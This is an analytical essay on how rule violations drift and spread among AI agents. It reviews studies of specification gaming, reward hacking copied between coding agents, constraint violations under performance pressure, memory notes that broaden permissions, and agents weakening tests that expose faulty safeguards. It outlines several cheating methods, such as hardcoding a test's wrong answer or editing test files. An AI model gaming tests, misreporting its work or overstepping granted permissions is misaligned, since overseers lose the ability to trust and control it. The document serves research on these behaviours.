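Armstrong's idea helps norm-learning agents with one problem but may worsen another. A robot that understood the 100 cm rule as "don't alarm pedestrians" would have a reason to avoid speeding past them as well as passing too close. But a norm learner gets some of its examples from other robots, while Armstrong's come from designers, who choose what to forbid. A robot that sees a thousand uneventful passes at 60 cm and generalises well may conclude that people don't mind robots near them. It may then pass close to someone with a guide dog, which no earlier robot had done.

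Yudkowsky's own preference has the same problem. In the Arbital article, he favoured AI that takes only approved kinds of action over AI that may do anything not explicitly banned. A robot that does only what it has seen others do without trouble already works from a list of approved actions, but the protection is lost if the other robots keep adding to the list.

### How far language models meet the conditions

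Pavements are rich domains, and nobody has fully specified what pedestrians want. The condition about search is more doubtful. A language model learns from a vast number of examples, and it isn't obviously maximising any single quantity when it writes a reply. A commenter named Paul raised a version of this doubt under Yudkowsky's article. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise something explicit and patch it with penalties, because that approach "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky expected that advanced systems would end up maximising something over a rich space whatever their designers intended.

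Most leading models now go through reinforcement learning, which moves them closer to meeting the condition. In this form of training, a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings that allowed specification gaming, which means scoring well by doing something nobody wanted. In one setting, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it by logging an invalid sale, such as one with too large a discount. Every frontier model tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most settings.

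They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. On average it rose by 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others, which fits the models' heavy training on code and mathematics. Some of the increase may reflect ability more than inclination, since the earlier versions sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a separate benchmark on which this kind of training raised exploit rates from 0.6% to 13.9%.

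Telling the models not to use a particular exploit made all of them use it less often except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the coding settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that such an instruction has to name the exploit, and that designers usually won't know every exploit in advance. They tested models released in 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones.

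Misunderstood limits don't explain all of this. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets. Their rates of breaking ethical, legal or safety constraints ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most models did so in at least a quarter of cases. Some later judged their own conduct unethical, which looks more like giving a constraint too little weight than misunderstanding it. The 0.0% rate shows that a capable model can keep to its constraints under pressure.

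Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the patching story in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes people had found and closed. They removed the historical fixes and trained a model to propose plans that scored well under the remaining rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, they added a rule against it and continued. The model rediscovered the loopholes that 61% of the historical fixes had closed.

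In the airline environment, where a traveller earns points for arriving cheaply, one plan matched nine of ten real loopholes. It suggested buying a ticket to a further city and getting off at the connection, with only hand luggage because a checked bag would go on to the final city. In five environments, Liu and colleagues extended the training from 10 rounds to 100. The model kept finding loopholes to the end, and its later plans often kept the old trick while matching the wording of the new rules more closely. Raising the penalties as much as 20-fold delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many the model eventually found.

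This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted, but partly because of how the experiment works. A plan that broke a patch got no reward, and a plan that obeyed the patches and beat the previous best score got extra, so the training rewarded plans just outside the latest prohibition. The untrained model could also find many of the loopholes. When the experimenters sampled the same number of plans from it, those plans matched 54% of the historical fixes. The highest scores mostly came early, so the patches may have reduced the gains from exploitation even though they didn't stop it.

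Evidence of this kind often comes from artificial situations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judged that a well-known 2025 demonstration of specification gaming measured roughly what it claimed to, but expressed more caution about how far the result extends. Many experiments also give models tasks they can't complete honestly. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes persistence as a precursor of gaming, because an agent that keeps optimising after it runs out of legitimate options may start looking for loopholes. A delivery robot with a realistic schedule would have less reason to look for them than one that is always late.

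Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) present the main evidence against a shared direction in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ran models many times on the same tasks and split the errors into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. They call the share of error due to variance "incoherence". Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, and on the hardest questions larger models were sometimes more incoherent than smaller ones. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If agents mostly fail at random, their deviations from a norm should mostly cancel.

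But a small bias is enough to cause drift. If robots' passes average 2 cm inside the inferred limit, with a standard deviation of 6 cm, the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 36, so their errors are 90% incoherent. If each generation infers its limit by averaging the passes of 25 such robots, after 25 generations the bias has moved the limit by 50 cm, while the random part has typically moved it by about 6 cm. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers makes errors less incoherent, and averaging many agents' conduct does much the same. Most of their tasks also gave a model no reason to err in one direction rather than another, whereas a robot that saves time on every close pass has a reason to pass too close.

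### Direction that no agent intends

The bias can come from how the operator selects settings, even if no robot prefers a closer pass. Suppose ten robots all try to leave exactly 100 cm, but calibration errors with a standard deviation of 2 cm make some pass closer and some wider. The operator looks only at delivery times, without considering passing distance, and copies the fastest robot's settings into the next ten, which vary around those settings in turn. If passing distance is all that separates the robots' times, the fastest is the one that passes closest, on average about 3 cm closer than the setting its group started from. After ten generations, the fleet passes at about 69 cm.

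Reinforcement learning selects among one model's attempts in a similar way. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model never saw the simulator's list of possible actions or the rules that determined their effects. It wrote plans, and training made high-scoring plans more likely. The trained model matched 61% of the historical fixes, compared with 43% for a version that received the same growing list of patches but no training.

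Competition between companies can do this too. If customers choose the quicker delivery service, a company whose robots keep to 100 cm loses orders to one whose robots pass at 90 cm. It has to reduce its distance or accept the loss, even though its managers may sincerely prefer the wider one. Boards face similar pressure when they match a rival's offer to keep a chief executive. An inspector who examined the robots for a tendency to push limits might find nothing, because the pressure comes from selecting robots and companies by delivery time. An operator who instead copied the robot with the fewest complaints would probably widen the distance.

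## Do AI agents copy one another's violations?

A delivery robot that passes too close moves the norm only if other robots learn from its example. That they do was an assumption in the story of the first town. Researchers have begun testing whether real AI agents copy one another, mostly in 2026 and often with programming tasks. Their results range from almost no copying to nearly universal copying. Much of the difference depends on what the agents could see of one another's work and whether anyone had approved that work.

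### A test that only a cheat can pass

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with AI coding agents, registering the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments cover 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in. The paper is a preprint that hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test required a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited changing the tests or writing code that treats the test inputs as special cases. If an agent couldn't do the task properly, it was supposed to write ABORT and explain why. An agent could pass every test only by breaking the rules, for instance by adding a line that returned the wrong answer for that one input. This is a kind of reward hacking, which means exploiting a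 flaw in the grading to earn a good score.

Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic checker labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted the cheating programs and rejected the honest ones.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In the first round of the team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the checker would accept code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team agents who had an empty record but didn't get the sentence cheated in 4 of 68, about the same rate as agents working alone without it.

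Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison is weak evidence of copying on its own, because a team with no cheaters may have had a less tempting problem. So Vaid took code from real cheaters, put it in the records of new agents and changed one thing at a time. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of these experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

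| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only the sentence about acceptance | 44% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
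| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

A single accepted cheat produced most of the increase in cheating that three did. In an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats on record, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 44% of the time with none, 96% with one and 100% with three. The rates were 9%, 86% and 94% for gpt-4.1, and 17%, 58% and 68% for gpt-5.6-terra. An agent that estimated the limit from its teammates' average conduct should have responded more gradually. These agents behaved more like the robot that takes the closest unpunished pass as its limit, because one bad example can change that limit.

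Unlike that robot, the agents knew the rule. Their instructions stated it, and they broke it after seeing that somebody else had done so successfully. They resemble the shuttle engineers, who had the original standard in their files, more than the young fishers, who had never heard of theirs.

### Permission or a method

Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may work as permission by showing the agent what the group tolerates. It may also just show it a method, since the agent has been struggling with a test that no correct program can pass and now sees code that passes it.

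The label experiments support the permission explanation. Agents saw the same cheat in each condition, so they had the same method available, but they copied it far more often when the checker had accepted it. In their written reasoning, agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying. This is weaker evidence, because a model's stated reasons can leave out what caused its behaviour. Vaid also measured activity inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 was working alone and 1 was being told outright that cheating was allowed. Agents scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this result adds little support.

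But permission can't be the whole explanation, because most agents copied the cheat even when the record labelled it rejected. An agent could still run the rejected code and see it pass the visible tests. Similarly, the AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

A note that the test was faulty also reduced copying, from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1 and from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. Perhaps some agents had mistaken the cheat for a correct reading of an odd requirement. If so, some of the apparent rule-breaking in these experiments is confusion about whether to follow the written problem or the test.

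Warnings greatly reduced cheating before the checker had accepted the cheat, but were much less effective afterwards. With an unlabelled record, one warning in the team chat cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference, as 53 of 84 cheated. When the record held the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the checker had accepted the cheat, however, 82% still cheated after a warning. A warning also had almost no effect when an honest agent left it in the record, above its own code.

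Agents in NormGym, by contrast, learned very little from watching others go unpunished. They had to notice that nothing had happened, whereas here the checker marked the act "accepted", and copying it solved the agent's immediate problem. A pedestrian's silence is more like the NormGym case, so the near-universal copying here doesn't measure how strongly agents respond to silence.

### Spread through a network and to a new problem

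Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of free agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent's first cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% by that later round. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

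The planted cheater probably wasn't the source of most early cheating, because it had only six neighbours and about 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated early. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, possibly because they had seen honest work fail. In a separate experiment where nobody had shown agents how to cheat, 14% cheated after seeing that six honest teammates' code had failed the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record.

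The network result also comes from a single programming problem. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though those networks also had a planted cheater. A cheat can therefore spread widely or not at all, and two problems are too few to explain the difference.

Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if the first agent's record had been empty. The tendency to cheat mostly didn't carry over through notes alone.

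### When a teammate only talks about cheating

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) found a much smaller effect with a similar task. The researchers, who work in criminology and information technology, wanted to test an old theory that people learn to break rules from their companions. The theory is hard to test on people because they choose their friends, and delinquents may choose friends who are already delinquent. AI agents avoid this problem because they can't choose their teammates.

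They put 1,260 agents from seven models into teams of three with a scripted fourth member. Each agent had a different programming task with one faulty test. After every agent had run its tests, the fourth member posted a message in the team chat or stayed silent. In some teams it admitted writing the expected answer into its code and added, "Everyone does it with these broken suites." In others it reported that it had followed the specification, left the test failing and explained why.

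When the teammate was silent, 62.9% of agents cheated. The rate was 66.2% after the teammate admitted cheating and 55.7% after it described the honest course. These are averages across models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Cheated with a silent teammate | Cheated after the honest message | Cheated after the admission | Had cheated before the teammate spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
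| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.1% |

The average increase of 3.3 percentage points in the cheating rate came from DeepSeek and Qwen. DeepSeek's rate rose by 20 points out of a possible 21.7. Two other models always cheated, so their rates could not rise. Neither Claude model's rate changed, although more than 90% of their agents read the message.

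The admission had a clearer effect on how cheating agents justified themselves. After it, 13.7% of those who cheated described cheating as normal or common practice, compared with 3.4% of those with a silent teammate. For DeepSeek, the figures were 35.6% and 2.1%. Agents treated one teammate's remark as a rule of their own group, and seldom repeated that everyone does it. A Kimi agent wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", and a DeepSeek agent told its user that it was following the team's established practice.

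Psychologists find the same confusion between common and approved behaviour in people, but here the experimenters contributed to it, because the message stated that cheating was common and the agents didn't have to infer this from conduct. The justifications were also hard to code, and the two AI models that coded them agreed only moderately after correcting for chance. The difference is still probably real, because a human who coded a sample without knowing the conditions found an even larger gap. In that sample, 7 of 56 cheaters made such claims after the admission, compared with none of 52 with a silent teammate.

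### Why the two effects differ so much

The lack of room to rise explains some of the gap between these studies, but the difference in their odds ratios is too large for that to be the only cause. Odds ratios compare the odds of cheating under two conditions, so they give little weight to models that always or never cheat. In Vaid's pooled results, seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds by about 119. In the study by Ozer and colleagues, which compared agents of the same model on the same task, the teammate's admission roughly doubled them.

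The instructions probably contributed. Ozer and colleagues told every agent that its task would be accepted when all tests passed, that it had already failed three times and that the team lead had criticised it. In Vaid's experiments, a similar sentence about acceptance was enough to raise gpt-5.6-luna's cheating from 6% to 44%. Many agents in the chat study therefore had this permission, or something like it, before their teammate sent any messages. They were also told not to modify the test file, but were not explicitly forbidden to write special cases into their code.

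The timing of the teammate's message also mattered. Most GPT-5.6 Sol agents had already written the cheat when the message arrived, and none of them read it. Ozer and colleagues conclude that a peer can influence only agents that are still deciding. This fits the results for DeepSeek and Qwen, but not those for Gemini. Almost all Gemini agents had begun honestly, and they read the message in 95.8% of cases, yet they cheated nearly every time regardless of what it said.

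The most important difference may be what the agents could copy. In Vaid's teams, the record held working code. Ozer and colleagues deliberately gave every agent a different task so that nobody could copy a solution, and the agents' teammate offered only a description and an excuse. Vaid's results suggest that such messages have little effect, since a chat message endorsing the cheat changed nothing when agents could already see the code. Neither study tested this directly by giving the same agents, with the same instructions, either the message or the code.

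Both studies found that honest messages had more influence than dishonest ones, partly because violation rates were already high and had more room to fall than to rise. But an honest teammate also provides evidence that an agent can leave a test failing and still hand in its work.

### The agents that did not follow

Claude Opus 5.5 was the only commercial model in Vaid's experiments that never copied a cheat. In all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. It evidently understood the problem, so its restraint didn't come from failing to work out how to cheat.

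Vaid tested only one model from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, which is too little evidence to conclude that Anthropic's models are generally immune. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The ranking of models may change with the version or the setting.

The holdouts can also behave differently among different agents. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, four each with agents from a single model and one with a mixture. They report that agents with the same underlying model behaved differently in the mixed town. The researchers work for the company that built the simulation. With only one mixed town, it is also hard to separate the influence of neighbours from the differences that would ordinarily arise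 between two long simulations.

In the chat study, the Claude agents abstained from cheating and also told the user about their teammate's cheating in about 87% to 97% of their final reports, while the other models did so in at most 20%. Few agents objected in the chat. After the admission, agents in only 9 of 140 teams posted anything, and just two, both Claude Opus, urged the teammate to come clean. Telling teams that a human auditor read the chat raised the share of agents that posted about their own tasks from 3.2% to 6.3%, but most of those posts described the faulty test.

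An agent learning norms from other agents can't see disapproval that goes only to the user. A newcomer reading one of those chats would usually have found a confession and no response. Suppose a delivery robot complains to its operator about another robot's close pass. A third robot, learning norms from what it sees on the street, sees the close pass and no reaction, and may conclude that the pass was acceptable.

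### Peers who were fined and peers who got away with it

Some agents learn from both what a rule-breaker did and what happened to it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The assistant's instructions stressed saving money.

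Information about enforcement could make the agents less compliant. When the regulation was worded neutrally and no fine was mentioned, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 60% of the time. When it learned that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it did so 8% of the time. The fine was no more than the extra cost of complying, so an agent that compared the two would take the risk. The delivery robot is in a similar position, because the time it saves outweighs the occasional complaint.

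News that a peer had been fined reversed this. Under the same weak enforcement, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model overall, barely responded. News that a peer had escaped an audit reduced compliance less consistently. The drop was statistically significant in only two models, Nemotron 3 Super (41 percentage points) and Grok (28 points).

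The experiment doesn't quite show that agents always learn more from punishment than from impunity. If they did, visible penalties could outweigh many unpunished violations. But the models that hardly ever complied had plenty of room to improve and almost none to get worse. Each rate also comes from at most 25 trials, enough to establish a rise from 8% to 92% but not a difference of 10 points.

Deadlines had a stronger influence than peers. When an employee said a deadline was close, every model's compliance fell to 9% or below under the neutral wording and weak enforcement. If a group of agents starts breaking a rule at the end of a quarter, they may all be responding to the same deadline rather than copying one another.

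Agents may also follow a group to fit in, even if the group has no useful information. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on whether a room should display a banana or an apple. Each model had a stated preference and was told that its peers preferred the other fruit. Four of the six switched to their peers' choice more often when the ballot showed their names than when it was anonymous. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to whether the ballot was anonymous, but it conformed much more when it was told that the vote would affect later evaluations of its performance.

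Since the peers had no extra information about the fruit in either condition, the difference suggests that the models were adjusting to social pressure. If the same pressure affects conduct, an agent could copy a teammate's method because others are watching, even when it doesn't need the method. However, choosing a fruit breaks no rule, so the experiment can't show how strong the pressure would be when conforming means breaking one.

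### Groups that tip one way or the other

A violation may benefit an agent only if enough others join in. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Tipping Process* with eight agents that played a game for three rounds. Each agent chose whether to put its money into a shared pool. If at least a set number did so, capital grew by 20%. Otherwise, those that had contributed lost 20% and the rest kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw what the others had chosen and whether enough had contributed.

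Han and colleagues call joining the pool collusion, and they trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid it. When success required four agents, one training method reduced first-round collusion from 76.8% to 57.1% and another reduced it to 35.7%, but the rates rose again over the following rounds. When success required two or four agents, early successes led more agents to join. When it required six or eight, early failures discouraged them, and collusion often fell almost to zero by the last round.

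The same initial behaviour can lead to opposite results, depending on how many agents must join. If each of eight agents independently has a 57% chance of joining, at least four will join in about 78% of first rounds, but at least six will join in only about 26%. Most groups that need four would therefore start with a success, which encourages joining in the next round, while most groups that need six would start with a failure. In one of the games that needed four, five agents joined in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

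The game is weaker evidence about violations than its vocabulary suggests. In Han and colleagues' example prompt, agents choose between "invest" and "keep money". No rule forbids investing, and everyone's capital grows when enough agents invest, so most people would call investing cooperation. The experiment shows that a few rounds of experience can override a trained preference and that early results largely determine the direction of the change, but it doesn't show agents giving up something they recognised as a norm.

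Conventions are choices that matter only because others make them too. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Science Advances), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) rewarded pairs of language-model agents for choosing the same word from a short list. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes how such groups can settle on a common word, sometimes one that individual agents would seldom choose. Ashery and colleagues also added committed minorities, agents that kept using an alternative word whatever the others did, and found that they could get the rest of the group to adopt it. A minority may find it much harder to overturn a rule that protects somebody, because nobody has a reason to defend one arbitrary word against another.

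A minority had less success in the public goods game run by Muralidharan and colleagues. After 10 or 20 rounds, the team replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers whose idea of an acceptable contribution was half the group's. Contributions dropped at once. Within five rounds, the gap between the newcomers and the rest had nearly closed in groups that had played 20 rounds beforehand, but had only narrowed in those that had played 10. Groups recovered better when agents could discuss what to do. Unlike the committed minority in Ashery and colleagues' study, these newcomers also moved towards the group.

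The agents' reported expectations may help explain why groups can recover. On average, an agent that had contributed one unit less than it thought acceptable raised its next contribution by about 0.21 units, compared with about 0.17 units when it had contributed one unit less than it thought typical. Beliefs about what is acceptable therefore influenced behaviour somewhat more than beliefs about what is typical, although not in every model, and GPT-4o-mini showed almost no such influence. This could slow drift, as long as agents don't lower their standard of what is acceptable as their conduct worsens.

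### The Hugging Face incident

Ozer and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt on how AI agents behaved and collaborated during a real hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the report with Redwood Research.

Collaboration in an incident is harder to interpret than copying in an experiment, because agents facing the same task have similar reasons to look for the same shortcut, and some might well try it alone. To tell whether the agents influenced one another, investigators would need to know what each agent had read before it acted, or compare them with a similar group that couldn't communicate.

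### Spreading without growing

Most of these experiments test whether violations spread, but not whether they escalate. In Vaid's live teams and networks, the material agents saw in each new round did include real cheats by other agents. But the outcome is only whether an agent cheated, because a program either passes the faulty test or fails it. The rise from 11% to 30% in the networks therefore shows that more agents cheated, but not whether any of them cheated more seriously than the agent it copied.

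The data might still contain some evidence of whether later agents moved on to worse violations. Vaid counted three kinds of act as cheating: naming particular test inputs in the code, adjusting a value to satisfy a test, and modifying the test file. Tampering with the tests is arguably worse than adding one odd line to a program, so counting each kind separately in each round would show whether the cheating became more serious. The chat study's measure of cheating also combines edited test files with special cases in the code, and the purchasing study likewise has a yes-or-no outcome.

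Two of the experiments involve a quantity that can change gradually. Han and colleagues had eight agents bargain for six rounds over a shared number, such as the noise limit for a nightlife district. Some agents represented business owners who wanted a higher limit, and others represented residents who wanted a lower one. After each round, the number moved according to the agents' proposals and the scores they gave one another. The experimenters counted a violation whenever an agent failed to propose a move in the direction its role required.

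Violations were most common when one side had a single agent facing seven opponents, and lone agents were especially likely to give way. For the untrained Qwen model and GPT-4.1-mini, violations became more frequent as the rounds went on. But this behavior is nearly the reverse of boundary-pushing, because the agents were instructed to push the number and broke their role when they stopped pushing. The agents also weren't trying to infer an acceptable noise level from what others had done.

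The public goods game comes closer, because contributions run from 0 to 10 and agents form a view of what is acceptable. Adding four newcomers with a lower standard was a large disturbance, and the group mostly recovered. But that disturbance happened only once, whereas a boundary-pushing agent would work out the group's new norm after each round and contribute a little less than that. Repeating the experiment with newcomers who always contributed half a unit less than they thought acceptable would come much closer to testing the drift of the delivery robots.

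Contagion can still make drift more likely, even if it doesn't make any violation larger. In the examples of mixed robot towns, the share of robots that pushed stayed fixed, and a learner that used the median kept its limit as long as that share was below half. If agents start pushing after they see others do it, the share can grow past half. Agents that refuse to copy, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, would help prevent this. They would not protect a learner that takes its limit from the worst accepted example it can find, which is roughly how gpt-5.6-luna behaved.

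## How does one agent's behaviour reach the next learner?

The agents in Vaid's experiments copied teammates whose work they could see. For a limit to drift across generations, the influence of an agent's behaviour must also outlast the agent. New delivery robots could watch older ones on the pavement, but most AI agents never see their predecessors at work. They can still learn from them through stored notes, training data, people who have adapted to machines, and the products companies build. The evidence is much stronger for some of these routes than for others.

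### Notes and memories

A language model normally starts each session without any information from the last one. Developers can change this by letting an agent save text that later sessions load. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, describes how agents pass on memories this way. An agent condenses an experience into a short entry, stores it, and later retrieves the entries that best match its task. A new version that replaces the agent can inherit the whole store.

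Lin and colleagues argue that this process favours some memories over others. An entry that helps finish tasks keeps proving useful, while a caution against running a user's code outside a protected environment seldom matches a query, and the agent may eventually prune it. The agent's successors then have no record that the caution existed, like the young fishers who never heard about the large fish. The survey's tests measured whether malicious entries would persist, so they don't show how often cautions are lost this way in ordinary use.

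In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent's memory could make it less safe without an attacker. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved strategies distilled from its attempts to memory. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. They suspected that the agent followed its past experience too uncritically. When they told it to treat memories as references, refusals rose to 66.9%, which fits that explanation but leaves most of the drop unexplained. Programming advice filling the prompt may account for some of the rest, because it could make any request look like another coding task.

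Memory can also change an agent's conduct suddenly rather than in small steps. In another of their experiments, a simulated customer-service agent kept a record of its dealings for 100 rounds, and the experimenters tested it every ten. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it became much worse. According to the logs, it had just granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it treated that one result as a rule, associating refunds with good ratings.

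An agent can also widen a permission while writing it down. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to stop asking for confirmation during a minor chore, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. The agent then writes a note for future sessions. Of 599 such notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average on a five-level scale of scope.

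Fresh sessions loaded these notes and faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as a large payment run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking the user in about 80% of cases with a note and under 1% without one. A raw transcript of the original conversation usually had a smaller effect than the note, so much of the problem came from how the notes were written. Agents also sometimes applied the transcript too broadly, even though it doesn't broaden what was said, so part of the problem came from how they read it.

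Summarising can therefore shift a norm by itself. Nobody in the experiment wanted to extend the permission, but the agent left out a condition, so the permission covered more. Leaving a condition out of a prohibition makes it stricter, so summarising doesn't always make agents laxer. When users described being hurt by uncritical feedback, the resulting notes led Claude Opus 4.7 to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

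If every successor rewrote the note and widened it by two levels, a permission at the bottom of the scale would reach the top after two rewrites. Liang and colleagues didn't test this, but they had agents maintain one note over ten sessions of legitimately correcting out-of-date software tests. They then gave the agents correct tests that exposed broken safeguards, such as a permission check that granted unknown users administrator rights. In 82% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% without a note. With a note from just one session, the rate was already 54%, so most of the increase came from the first session.

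Models differed greatly in how they used such notes. On a separate benchmark where agents can pass only by cheating, the notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%.

### Code that outlives its author

Agents also inherit finished work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, came close to testing successive generations. They trained source models that passed coding tests by trickery, such as ending the program before the tests could register a failure. A coder without this training saw several of the source's passing programs and then wrote its own. Each later coder saw passing programs from the coder before it, not from the source.

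Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the tricks. On tasks that a model could solve honestly at most half the time, tricks persisted in several chains after the source had gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one trick became more common as the chain went on.

Hu and colleagues derived a condition for this. Suppose each coder sees *n* earlier programs and a small share *x* of all passing programs are tricks. The chance that the coder sees one is about *nx*. If it then uses the trick with probability *a*, and passes honestly with probability *h* when it sees no tricks, the share in the next generation is roughly

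new *x* = (*na*/*h*) × *x*

Tricks spread when *na*/*h* is above 1 and die out when it is below 1, the same threshold that determined whether the robots' limit settled. If *n* is 5, *a* is 0.1 and coders pass honestly 90% of the time, the share of tricks falls by almost half at each hand-over. On harder tasks, where they pass honestly only 30% of the time, the share grows by two-thirds. The coders are no more willing to cheat on the harder tasks, but there is less honest work to copy.

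The trick became easier to pass on along Gemini's chains, but no more serious. The comments that justified it grew more frequent and more persuasive. Hu and colleagues tested how easily it spread by showing programs to Qwen3-235B and letting it revise its own code after a failure. Qwen adopted a trick in 15.8% of the tasks it had first failed when shown five programs from the original source, and in 82.8% when shown five from the sixth coder in one of Gemini's chains. The source models' training was designed to produce cheating, so these results don't show how often such a chain would start.

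Other lineages have improved. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), earlier versions of an agent rewrote the code of later ones. The first version exploited flaws in the grading in 55% of test cases, and later versions did so in 39% and then 32%, although nobody had selected them for this. There were only 38 cases, so the whole fall amounts to about nine cases, and the experiment doesn't identify which rewrites were responsible. Inherited notes can also contain warnings. In *Hyperagents* (2026), an agent that rewrites itself built a memory file without being told to, and it noted in one entry that generation 65 had over-corrected.

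In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) uses 847 simulated workflows to project how agents decline over long use, including a 42% fall in task success. Rath modelled the agents on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models instead of recording real ones for months, and describes the results as projections. They show what would follow if the simulation's assumptions were right. Rath's main index also compares agents with their own early behaviour, so an agent that changed for the better could lose points too.

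### Training on other models' output

Developers train new models partly on text from the internet, and older models wrote some of that text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme version of this. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and later generations wrote repetitive nonsense. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data.

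A bell curve shows why rare material disappears first. Suppose a model estimates the mean and variance of 100 passing distances, then generates 100 new distances for the next model to fit. A sample usually contains few extreme values, and the standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is 1% too low on average. This error compounds, so after 100 generations only about 37% of the original variance remains on average, and very wide and very close passes have become much rarer.

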